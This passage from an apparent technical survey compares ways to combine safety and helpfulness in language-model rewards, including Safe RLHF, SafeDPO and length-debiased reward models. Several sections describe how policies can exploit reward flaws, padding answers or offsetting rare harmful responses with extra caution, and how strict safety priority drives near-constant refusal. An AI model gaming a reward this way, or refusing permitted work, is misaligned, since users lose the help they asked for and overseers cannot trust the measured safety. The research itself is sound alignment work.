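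A further theorem bounds the probability of any safety failure when the policy and the learned reward are imperfect. The bound is a constant times ε, where ε is the policy's shortfall from the optimum plus four times the error in the learned reward. For the weights above, the constant is about 1.04, so a policy with no shortfall and a reward error of 0.01 would fail at most about 4% of the time. But 0.01 is a very small error for a reward that spans more than 300 points, and the error has to stay below it in every possible situation. Training a network gives only a low average error on data like the training set.

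The version for many steps requires a single step's safety margin to outweigh all the rewards that could follow. Nayebi notes that larger weights cannot achieve this when γ is 1/2 or more, and suggests clipping rewards. Clipping every step to the same range would shrink the margin along with the future rewards, so it doesn't obviously help. The limit on γ is stricter for irreversible effects. Their weight, α₄, is the smallest of the four safety weights and can meet the condition only if γ is below 1/9, which makes the agent give very little weight to future rewards.

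### Whether strict priority is worth having

Supporters of strict priority worry about trading safety for other objectives. Huang and colleagues argue that methods that balance objectives can reduce safety to gain helpfulness, and that even a small loss of safety is unacceptable when the stakes are high. Shakerinava and colleagues give the example of a route planner that can cut through an unsafe area. With a penalty on risk, the planner can still take a short cut through part of the area, while with strict priority it takes the safe route. According to Skalse and colleagues, strict priority also suits a developer who wants a policy to be as safe as possible but doesn't know how much safety is achievable.

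Under strict priority, even a trivial difference in safety determines which response is chosen. Almost every useful answer carries some tiny risk that a refusal avoids, so a policy that put safety strictly first would nearly always refuse. Measurement error makes this worse. Suppose two responses are equally safe but have helpfulness scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and the judge's safety scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. Strict priority then picks the less helpful response half the time, because the safety scores differ only by random error. A weighted sum that counts safety 101 times as much as helpfulness picks it 29% of the time, and one that counts safety 20 times as much picks it only 0.2% of the time.

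In the running example, a weight of 20 still ranks A first, and greater helpfulness can offset a safety loss of at most 0.05. A moderate weight or a threshold therefore seems better than strict priority for a graded score from a judge model. Shakerinava and colleagues say that strict priority is appropriate only where objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon. One of their examples is keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed test environment. If a program can check whether the system stayed inside, most responses will tie on the first objective, so the second will regularly determine the ranking.

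## Constraining the policy instead of the reward

A developer who finds strict priority too demanding can set a limit on harm and make the policy as helpful as possible within it. This requires a separate score for harm, called a cost, and a training method that keeps the policy's costs within the limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach from reinforcement learning to language models, and most later methods are meant to fix one of its weaknesses.

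### Separate labels for help and harm

Dai and colleagues' annotators first mark each response as safe or unsafe. A response is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy. The annotators then rank the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Splitting the question raised agreement between annotators from 62% for a single overall preference to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety.

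A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A cost model learns from the harm rankings and the safety labels together. For a pair in which a is more harmful than b, its loss is

loss = −log σ(c(a) − c(b)) − log σ(s(a) · c(a)) − log σ(s(b) · c(b))

where c is the cost and s is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. In effect, they compare each response with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero. The labels therefore give the scale the meaningful zero that comparisons lack.

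### Finding the multiplier

Dai and colleagues start from the requirement that every response cost at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they relax it to a limit τ on the average cost. Training then works with the quantity

average reward − λ · (average cost − τ)

where λ is a multiplier that is never negative. Training alternates between two updates. One changes the policy to increase this quantity at the current λ. The other raises λ if the recent average cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below. In Dai and colleagues' first round, λ started at 1, and an average cost 5 above the limit would have raised it by about 5% per update.

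While λ is fixed, the policy is simply maximising the weighted sum r − λ · c, so the policy formula applies to that sum. Suppose a starting model gives two responses equal probability. X has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and Y has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1. The formula multiplies the sum by β, and with β = 5 (0.2 in the notation of papers that divide by β) the results are:

| λ | Probability of X | Average cost |
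|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0.85 |
| 0.14 | 75% | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.47 | 10% | −0.8 |

The average cost falls as λ rises, so training can search for the λ that just meets the limit. For a limit of zero, λ is 0.25. For a limit of 1, the policy complies without any penalty, so λ drops to zero. Safety beyond the limit earns no extra reward, whereas under strict priority it would still come before helpfulness.

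The earlier example of policies X and Y with refusals showed that no reward function can represent a limit on average harm, and the multiplier doesn't change that. At λ = 0.25, the weighted sum has the same best policy as the constrained problem, but it ranks other policies differently. It gives the same score to a policy that always gives X and one that always gives Y, although only the second meets the limit. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that constrained training amounts to doing well under the worst multiplier in a range. The worst multiplier is the largest one for a policy over the limit and zero for a policy under it.

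Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open model, for three rounds with limits of 0, −3 and −3. The share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Helpfulness also rose by 364 Elo points, which means the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with the original. They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none did as well. In theory, some fixed weight gives the same best policy as the constraint, so the adaptive multiplier probably helped by changing the course of training or by finding a value that the seven missed.

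Other researchers have reported weaker helpfulness results for Safe RLHF. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a method that trains one model per objective and averages their weights. On Mistral-7B, GPT-4o gave Safe RLHF 3.4 for helpfulness and the averaged model 4.9, with similar harmlessness scores of 8.5 and 8.7. On Llama-3.1-8B, Safe RLHF scored slightly higher on helpfulness, 5.9 against 5.8.

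### What an average hides

Suppose a policy produces 1,000 responses, of which 50 have a cost of 10 and 950 have a cost of −1. The average cost is (500 − 950) / 1,000 = −0.45, so the policy satisfies a limit of zero even though one response in twenty is harmful.

The harmless responses offset the harmful ones. At these costs, the limit permits up to 90 harmful responses in 1,000. If the harmless ones become more cautious and their cost falls to −2, it permits 166. A policy can therefore give more harmful responses and stay within the limit by being more cautious where there was already little danger. A stricter limit reduces the problem, but the developer still can't tell from the average how many responses are harmful.

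### A test on held-out prompts

Safe RLHF also gives no assurance that the finished policy meets the limit, because training relies on noisy estimates of the average cost. High-confidence RLHF, the method of Chittepu and colleagues that can return "No Solution Found", deals with this as follows:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the policy as in Safe RLHF, but require the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below τ. This margin makes the policy more likely to pass the test.
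3. Generate m responses to the test prompts and compute the upper bound U = mean cost + t · s / √m.
4. Return the policy if U is at most τ, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

Here s is the standard deviation of the test costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For a permitted failure probability δ of 10% and a large test set, t is about 1.28. (The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero whatever the limit, which is correct only when τ is zero.)

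The 1,000 responses above have a standard deviation of 2.4, so U is −0.35 and the policy passes. With 40 responses in the same proportions, U would be 0.05 and the policy would fail. The test therefore guards against too little data, but it still lets harmless responses offset harmful ones.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the procedure has a probability of at most δ of returning a policy whose true average cost is over the limit. The proof assumes unchanged prompts and a normally distributed sample mean. Normality is a poor assumption when harm is rare and extreme. If one response in 10,000 has a cost of 20,000 and the rest have a cost of −1, the true average is about 1, but a test of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of missing the bad case and passing the policy. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which needs only a known range of costs. It is more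 cautious than the t-test. For the earlier 1,000 responses, with costs known to lie between −1 and 10, it adds 0.37 to the mean, while the t-test adds 0.10.

The guarantee also covers the procedure as a whole, not each policy it returns. If training always produced policies slightly over the limit, nearly 10% of them could pass by luck, and every policy returned would be unsafe.

In 30 runs with a small model and δ = 10%, the procedure never returned an unsafe policy. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would occur only 4% of the time. But every policy passed the test, so the runs are evidence that the cautious training works, not that the test can catch bad policies. In another experiment, with five limits from 0 down to −12, Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest and high-confidence RLHF met all five, in one run each.

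The extra caution didn't visibly reduce helpfulness. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged the high-confidence model more helpful than the Safe RLHF model 55% of the time and less helpful 30%. A stricter limit can't raise the highest achievable reward, so the gain must come from other differences in training or from chance.

The limits are hard to interpret, because Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons and leave out the terms for safe and unsafe labels. A cost of zero therefore need not mark the boundary between safe and unsafe responses.

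### A fixed penalty

Adjusting the multiplier can make training unstable, and the theory behind it guarantees the limit only on average over the course of training. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, therefore keep λ fixed and maximise

average reward − λ · max(0, average cost − τ)

Below the limit, the policy pursues reward alone. Above it, the policy pursues the weighted sum r − λ · c.

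They prove that a policy that maximises this objective exactly is at least as helpful as the best policy within the limit, and that its average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max / ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. The reasoning is short. The best policy within the limit pays no penalty, so the maximiser must do at least as well after paying its own. Its penalty therefore can't exceed its lead in reward, which is at most R_max if rewards run from 0 to R_max. (The theorem also allows rewards down to −R_max. The lead can then be twice as large, so λ has to be doubled.)

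With R_max = 10 and ε = 0.01, λ has to be at least 1,000. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ and don't measure R_max, so the theorem gives no particular bound for the models they trained. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact maximum. Despite the method's name, nothing certifies the finished policy, and in the terms used here the method is a penalty. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the method limits the average cost and not the cost of each response.

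Their cost model may be the more useful contribution. It learns from safe and unsafe labels alone and gives each response a cost between 0 and 1. Because no cost is negative, harmless responses can't offset harmful ones. If the average cost is at most 0.05, at most 10% of responses can have a cost of 0.5 or more. The model agreed with human safety judgments about 92% of the time. It also seems less easily misled by keywords than Dai and colleagues' model. In one example, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the reply recommended calling a locksmith. The cost model gave that reply a cost of 0.05, while Dai and colleagues' model rated it unsafe.

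Pandit and colleagues also argue that comparisons outweigh the labels in Dai and colleagues' loss, because k responses give k(k − 1)/2 comparisons and only k labels. But that loss counts both responses' labels again for every pair, so the number of label terms grows as fast as the number of comparisons. If each response's cost could be set independently, and annotators never ranked a safe response as more harmful than an unsafe one, no safe response would end up with a positive cost. The keyword errors therefore probably come from something else, such as the training data or the weights that responses share.

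Human evaluators preferred the resulting policy to existing methods in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But any information that could assist harm is labelled unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, which is likely to make a policy less useful to people with good reasons for asking.

### Limiting the worst cases

A limit can also apply to the whole distribution of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, sort the costs of the starting model's responses from lowest to highest, do the same for the trained policy, and compare the two lists rank by rank. Ideally, the trained policy's cost is no higher at any rank, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. The constraint used in training is

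average over ranks of w · max(0, starting cost − trained cost) ≥ κ

The weights w set how much each rank counts. Equal weights cover the whole distribution, while putting all the weight on the last 5% of ranks targets the average cost of the worst 5% of responses.

This constraint ignores any rank where the cost has risen. Suppose every response from the starting model has a cost of 0, and the trained policy has the 1,000 costs from the earlier example. The cost fell by 1 at 950 ranks and rose by 10 at 50. With equal weights, the left-hand side is 0.95, although the average cost fell by only 0.45, so the equal-weight version is weaker than an ordinary limit on the average. With all the weight on the worst 5%, the left-hand side is 0 and the policy fails, as it should. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted average cost falls by at least κ if the cost doesn't rise at any rank, and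 they report that any rises usually shrink towards zero by the end of training.

The results, for a model with 3 billion parameters, fit this analysis. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 92% under equal weights and 94–97% under five weightings that emphasise high costs. A weighting that used only a single rank scored 88%. Putting all the weight on the worst cases gave the highest figure, 97%, but that policy was less helpful than Safe RLHF's. Three other weightings reached about 96% with roughly the same helpfulness as Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged one of these three less harmful than Safe RLHF 28% of the time, more harmful 20% of the time, and tied otherwise.

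### Editing the comparisons

Direct methods avoid reinforcement learning, but early ones still needed several stages or models. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) combines DPO with an adjustable multiplier, but relies on reward and cost functions trained beforehand. According to *BSO* (2026), SACPO trains a policy for helpfulness and then retrains it for safety.

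*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) requires only helpfulness comparisons in which each response is also labelled safe or unsafe. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the method swaps the two. It then runs DPO on the edited data, with an optional margin that widens the gap between safe and unsafe responses.

In the running example, suppose a response is safe if its safety score is at least 0.75. Annotators who judge only helpfulness prefer B to A and D to A. Editing the data keeps the first preference, because A and B are both safe, but reverses the second, because D is unsafe. The edited data follow the fixed-threshold rule from the discussion of strict priority, in which helpfulness matters only when comparing responses that are safe enough.

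SafeDPO requires every response to be safe, a demand that Dai and colleagues gave up. Kim and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, this problem has an exact solution and is equivalent to their objective. The reason is that the loss treats a safe response as preferred to any unsafe one, so it keeps falling as the gap between them grows, and the unsafe response's probability shrinks towards zero. In practice, however, training stops at a finite gap, and the data contain only a tiny fraction of the responses a model could give.

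Kim and colleagues report safety of nearly 100% in their tests, "at the cost of conservativeness". Liang and colleagues had less success with a similar rule, which compared two responses on helpfulness if both were safe and on harmlessness otherwise. GPT-4o scored the harmlessness of three base models trained with this rule at 6.3 to 6.5, compared with 7.5 to 8.5 for Safe RLHF. Training a model to prefer the less harmful of two unsafe responses may make that response more likely, which would explain part of the difference.

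### Choosing among finished responses

A developer can also apply the limit without changing the model's weights. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* with best-of-N, in which a model writes N responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λ · c. To set λ, they sample responses to a small set of prompts, use the policy formula to estimate the average cost at different values of λ, and search for the value that just meets the limit. Changing the limit takes a new search instead of a new training run, but generating each answer takes N times as much computation.

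This λ is exact only for methods that pick responses with the probabilities in the policy formula. Best-of-N does not do this, although they present λ as exact for methods that choose among complete responses, including best-of-N. In the example with X and Y, a limit of 0.5 gives λ = 0.14, at which the formula produces X 75% of the time. X then scores 0.86 and Y 0.64, so best-of-8 returns X whenever at least one of the eight samples is X, which happens 99.6% of the time. The average cost is then 0.99, almost twice the limit. In their experiments the chosen λ met the limit, but a developer would have to check this for each N.

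Their guarantee for the search itself is too loose to be useful in practice. Even with rewards and costs between −1 and 1, λ at most 1 and β equal to 1, it takes about 240 million sampled responses per prompt to bring one term in the error bound down to 0.1. They claim no guarantee for methods that steer the model word by word, and they call λ a heuristic in those methods.

According to the reward and cost models used for evaluation, best-of-N with a Llama model was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Safe RLHF did better overall.

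| Method | What it limits | Main assumptions | Measured effect on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average cost, without a guarantee for the final policy | Training settles at the right multiplier | Large gain over the starting model; well behind a rival on Mistral-7B |
| High-confidence RLHF | Average cost, with a chosen probability of failure | Normal sample mean, unchanged prompts | 55% wins and 30% losses against Safe RLHF |
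| Fixed penalty | Average cost, to within ε | Exact maximum, large enough λ | Preferred in about 60% of comparisons |
| Weighted ranks | Weighted cost relative to the starting model | Costs rise at no rank | Three of seven versions less helpful than Safe RLHF, the rest about equal |
| SafeDPO | Probability of any unsafe response | Exact solution, correct labels | More conservative answers |
| Best-of-N with a chosen λ | Average cost | Selection follows the policy formula | More helpful than SafeDPO |

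### Limits on a learned cost

All these limits depend on human judgments of harm, which SafeDPO uses directly and the other methods use through a cost model. Cost models make many mistakes. Dai and colleagues' model, trained on data from all three rounds, correctly classified 86% of test responses as safe or unsafe and ranked 70% of pairs correctly.

A larger test set shrinks the term t · s / √m, which measures sampling error, but doesn't correct any bias these mistakes introduce into the costs. If the cost model rates a policy's responses 0.5 too low on average, the true average could be as high as 0.15 even when the upper bound is −0.35. The stated failure probability doesn't account for this bias.

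Evaluations often share the problem. Chittepu and colleagues measured the weighted-rank policies with the same cost model used to train them. For best-of-N they used a separate cost model, but its labels came from a similar annotation scheme. When GPT-4o-mini scored the best-of-N responses instead, harmlessness was almost the same at λ = 0, 0.6 (the chosen value) and 2. They attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models, and they recommend relying on those models instead. They may be right, but the result is equally consistent with a penalty that lowers the measured cost more than the actual harm.

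The drop from 53.1% to 2.5% that Dai and colleagues reported is stronger evidence, because people labelled the final responses. A developer could run the high-confidence test on new human labels instead of modelled costs. The bound would then apply to the share of responses that annotators consider harmful.

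## Making a reward ignore irrelevant differences

A limit on harm does not stop a policy from padding its answers. In the running example, the developer also wants B and C to get the same reward, because C differs from B only in length. How firmly a developer can impose this kind of invariance depends mostly on whether the irrelevant changes can all be listed. For example, two answers can appear in only two orders, but nobody can list every way to reword a paragraph.

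### Exact methods

The simplest method is to leave the irrelevant feature out of the reward's inputs. If the reward is a formula over named scores and length is not one of them, B and C get the same reward whenever their scores match. Length can still affect the reward indirectly if the judge gives C a higher helpfulness score because it is longer.

A second method converts every variant to one standard form before scoring it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures four features that can sway reward models: the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. A program can delete the bold markers, turn exclamation marks into full stops and merge the paragraphs, so none of the three can affect the reward. But the policy then has no incentive to format a long answer readably. Length can't be standardized this way,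 because no program can cut all responses to 100 words without changing their content.

A third method scores every variant and takes the average. Suppose a judge model compares two responses, a and b, and prefers a with probability 0.7 when a comes first and 0.4 when a comes second. The average is 0.55 for a and 0.45 for b, and swapping the responses no longer changes the result. Averaging doubles the number of judge calls but adds no information about which response is better. For example, a judge that always picks the first response ends up at 0.5 for every pair.

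Averaging a reward over variants of an input gives exact invariance only if every variant leads back to the same set of variants. The order of two responses meets this condition, because swapping them twice restores the original order. Deleting a word does not, because each shortened text has new deletions of its own. Averaging also takes more computation for longer lists, since four answer options have 24 orders. Using only four rotations puts each option in each position once, but the result can still depend on which options are neighbours. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found position effects of 2% to 28% in the five reward models they tested.

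### Rewording

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, measured how badly reward models handle changes that should not matter. They started from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt has a better and a worse response, and applied 28 kinds of change. Some use fixed templates, some imitate natural noise such as typos and paraphrases, and some target code, mathematics or safety. They checked whether the model still preferred the better response, not whether its scores stayed the same, since wrapping both responses in quotation marks might fairly lower both scores. These are some of the results for one of the ten models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B:

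| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 91% | 92% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% | 75% |
| Lookalike characters from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Right and wrong maths solutions swap answer formats | 95% | 73% |
| Each program gets the other one appended, where it never runs | 93% | 15% |

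Random guessing would score 50%. The maths result arises because every right solution in RewardBench puts its answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under a heading, so a model can score well by recognising the box. Some of the other failures have exact remedies, since a program could replace the lookalike characters with ordinary letters or delete code that never runs, but paraphrase has none.

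Wu and colleagues therefore used a penalty. They had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each training response y as y′, and minimised

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where s is the response's rating in the training data and α is 10. They also tried simply adding the paraphrases to the data with the same ratings, which helped less. Two squared errors add up to twice the square of their average plus half the square of their difference. Adding the paraphrases therefore also penalises disagreement, but with a coefficient of 1/2 instead of 10.

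The table compares a model trained without the penalty with one trained with it:

| Category | Accuracy on original data | Accuracy after changes | Points lost to changes other than paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.9 → 8.3 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 17.1 → 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.1 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 21.9 → 16.6 |

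The paper's strongest result is that the penalty helped with kinds of change the model had never trained on. But part of the improvement in the last column comes from a lower starting point, and on safety the penalised model was less accurate both before and after the changes. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

Some of the benefit carried over to a policy's responses. When each reward model selected the best of 64 responses, or selected responses for fine-tuning, a judge model preferred the penalised model's results in up to 59% of cases. Among pairs of nearly equal length, it preferred them in 57–58% of cases for best-of-64 and 52% for fine-tuning. Each test had only 100 to 250 such pairs, so the 52% could easily be due to chance.

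In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) teach a reward model to ignore irrelevant features without naming them. They attach two answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie, so the model has to ignore the answers' differences, such as length or style. Combining these ties with pairs in which a language model had improved or worsened one real quality, such as accuracy, raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%. A model could satisfy the ties by giving every off-topic answer the same low score, while still favouring length in on-topic answers. However, the method also improved results on reWordBench, so this invariance does seem to carry over to on-topic answers to some extent.

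### Near-duplicates in the training data

Rewording can also distort training itself, when the data contain many versions of one answer and few of another. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a requirement against this. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ above zero, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two effects:

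- The new response and the existing one get rewards within δ of each other.
- No other reward, including the existing response's own, changes by more than δ.

The definition assumes that the data show the true share of annotators who prefer each response in every pair.

Bradley-Terry training fails this test even when it can fit a separate score to each response. In that case, it ranks responses by their average chance of beating the others in the pool, so adding a near-copy of one response can change how the others rank. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, 64% of choices favour a over b, 64% favour b over c, and 55% favour c over a. With one copy of each, a comes first. Adding a second copy of c puts b first, because b usually beats c and a usually loses to it.

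One remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. The loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses, so copies split a weight between them instead of each counting in full. The fitted reward then ranks responses by their weighted average chance of winning a comparison.

Suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, a is at (0, 0), b at (1, 0) and c at (1, 1). The weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A copy of c at (0.9, 1) reduces c's own weight to 0.025 and gets 0.395 itself, so together they have 0.42. If annotators treat the copy exactly like c, the average chances of winning are:

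| Data | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no copy | 53.0% | 50.0% | 47.0% |
| Equal weights, with a copy of c | 51.0% | 53.5% | 47.8% |
| New weights, no copy | 51.6% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| New weights, copy at distance 0.1 | 51.3% | 51.1% | 48.3% |
| New weights, copy at distance 0.2 | 51.0% | 52.0% | 48.3% |

The weights keep a in first place when the copy is 0.1 away but not when it is 0.2 away. The theorem guarantees only that some distance is small enough, and stretching the embedding along one axis changes which copies are that close. Halpern and colleagues make the same point in general terms. With this method, the developer doesn't need to find duplicates but must still decide when two responses count as close.

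The choice of space matters too. Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, with a language model playing three types of annotator. When they added descriptions about restaurants, near-copies of the food ones, the ordinary reward's top-ranked topic changed from romance to art, while the weighted reward still ranked romance first. They computed the weights over a 1,500-dimensional cube and concede that much of it may not correspond to any sensible answer. Romance also stayed first with a second choice of space, but one prompt is too little evidence to show that the choice rarely matters.

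### Length inside the embedding

Most reward models score an embedding, which has no single entry for length that a developer could delete. The language model computes the embedding from the whole response, so many of its numbers may vary with length. Suppose one number tracks the word count of the first paragraph, another the word count of the rest, and a third the total. Deleting the third would not stop the score from depending on length, because the scoring layer can add the other two.

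Fein and colleagues remove a direction instead of a single number. They had a model expand correct answers to maths problems from about 171 words to 477, and subtracted the average embedding of the short versions from that of the long ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p. They then replace each embedding h with

h′ = h − (p · h) p

If the scoring layer is linear with weights w, this subtracts (w · p)(p · h) from the reward, which is the part that depends on position along p.

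In an older reward model, the correction cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Several newer models had the opposite bias and too often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one, apparently because their developers had tried to remove length bias from the training data. When the five models picked the best of 64 responses to everyday prompts, the average absolute correlation between reward and length within each prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy in picking maths answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, while accuracy on a general test fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method did not work for sycophancy, because when the models agreed less with mistaken users, they either agreed less with correct users too or got worse in some other way.

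Removing one direction can leave traces of length in combinations of the remaining numbers, which a non-linear scoring layer could still use. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, therefore penalise mutual information, which measures dependence of any form. Ordinary correlation can miss a lot. A reward that peaks at medium length may have no correlation with length at all. In their method, a second network learns to predict an attribute of a pair, such as which response is longer, from the two embeddings. The penalty is

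λ · (average log-probability of the true attribute − average log-probability of attributes from randomly chosen pairs)

and it is zero when the embeddings don't help the prediction. (The printed loss has a minus sign in front of this term, which would reward dependence on length. The accompanying text makes clear that they mean to reduce it.) If the embeddings carried no information about length, no scoring layer could use it. But the second network only estimates that information, so this is still a penalty and not a guarantee.

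The axiom requires only that the reward stay the same when length changes and quality does not. Fein and colleagues test for this by comparing long and short versions of the same correct answer. Making the reward completely independent of length would also be a mistake. Suppose the longer response is better in 70% of pairs. A perfect reward model then prefers the longer response 70% of the time. A model whose choices are independent of length prefers it only 50% of the time, so it must get at least 20% of pairs wrong.

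The correlation also has to be measured within prompts, because policy training compares responses to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-tested a published correction that adjusts rewards for length. With all prompts pooled, the average size of the correlation across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the correlation was negative after the correction in all four newer models, and in three of them it was stronger than before.

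A plain penalty on length can do more damage. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model, deducting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words). Raising λ from 0 to 8 shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. They point out that penalising length discourages hedging, which takes words. A fixed deduction makes a reward ignore length only if it exactly cancels the reward model's own length bias; otherwise it leaves a different length bias.

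### A chain of small rewordings

A developer might simply demand that every small rewording leave the reward exactly unchanged. This fails because small rewordings add up:

1. Never take more than four tablets a day.
2. Do not take more than four tablets a day.
3. Try not to take more than four tablets a day.
4. Four tablets a day is usually enough.
5. Four tablets a day is usually enough, but some people take more.
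6. You can take more than four tablets a day.

Each sentence could pass as a loose rewording of the one before. If each step must leave the reward unchanged, the first and last sentences get the same reward, although the first is a warning and the last is dangerous advice. If the developer also requires the first to score higher, the consistency check described earlier merges all six sentences and reports a contradiction. When small steps connect every response to every other, only a constant reward stays unchanged at every step.

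An automatic similarity test does not prevent this. For some of their changes, Wu and colleagues accepted a new text if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. That is reasonable for a single change, but two in a row can add up to 91 degrees, where the similarity is about zero.

A tolerance avoids the contradiction. If each step may change the reward by at most δ, then n steps may change it by up to n · δ. With δ = 0.1, the first tablet sentence can outscore the last by up to 0.5. The paraphrase penalty works like a soft tolerance. When a reward gap G is spread evenly over n steps, the total penalty is α · G² / n. With α = 10, the penalty for a gap of 1 is 10 in a single step but only 2 over five steps. The definition of clone robustness also includes a tolerance.

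With a tolerance, rewording can still change the reward slightly, and policy training can magnify these small differences. A tolerance also limits how much the reward can change in response to a small edit that matters. "Mix these two cleaning products" and "Never mix these two cleaning products" differ by one word. If one-word changes count as small, the dangerous instruction can score at most δ below the safe one. The developer needs a distance measure that puts these two sentences far apart, but a measure that did so reliably would already have to capture much of what the reward model is supposed to learn.

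Standard forms avoid the gradual drift, because two responses either have the same form or they don't. But a standard form for meaning would have to draw a line between the first tablet sentence and the last, and the neighbouring sentences on either side of that line could get very different rewards. Exact invariance is safe for bold markers and presentation order, because changing them doesn't change the substance of a response.

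## Checking the guarantee after training and under optimisation

A reward can satisfy an axiom exactly and still produce a bad policy, because the axiom governs the scores the reward receives, while users meet the policy's responses. A developer can check the steps in between in this order:

1. Write down what the method guaranteed, how firmly, and for which inputs.
2. Test random inputs and bound the rate of violations.
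3. Search deliberately for violations.
4. Compare the scores that enter the reward with independent judgments of quality.
5. Train a policy on the reward and measure its behaviour at several points during training.

### Restating the guarantee

Suppose the developer in the running example has trained a monotone network on a judge's safety and helpfulness scores. The network guarantees feature monotonicity in those scores, but the guarantee doesn't cover the judge's mistakes or the policy's behaviour.

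For a certified network, the statement has to include the range of inputs the verifier covered. For a high-confidence safety test, it has to include the limit, the permitted probability of failure and the source of the prompts. With a penalty, all the evidence has to come from the later steps.

Even when a reward function is guaranteed by construction to satisfy its axioms, the code still needs some testing, because the proof covers only the design. A few thousand random tests will probably reveal programming errors such as swapped columns or a reversed sign.

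### What a clean sample shows

To test monotonicity, the developer can draw a random response, raise its safety score, keep the other inputs fixed and check that the reward doesn't fall. If violations occur at a rate p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance equals δ, the permitted probability of error:

p_max = 1 − δ^(1/n)

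With 3,000 clean tests and δ = 5%, the bound is 0.1%. At this confidence level it is always close to 3/n, so small samples give only a weak guarantee. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked an automated evaluator for false alarms and found none in 20 cases, but the true rate could still be as high as 13.9%.

Each violation increases the number of tests needed to maintain the bound. Keeping it at 0.1% takes about 4,700 tests if one fails, 6,300 if two fail and 10,500 if five fail. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same kind of bound to control policies, suggests adding tests only while a pass still looks feasible. This saves work but weakens the guarantee unless the developer corrects for it. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and passes the model if none fail. If exactly one fails, the developer continues to 4,700 tests and passes the model if there are no more failures. A model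 with a true violation rate of 0.1% then passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The tests also have to be independent. Ten responses to each of 300 prompts are not 3,000 independent tests if violations cluster on particular prompts.

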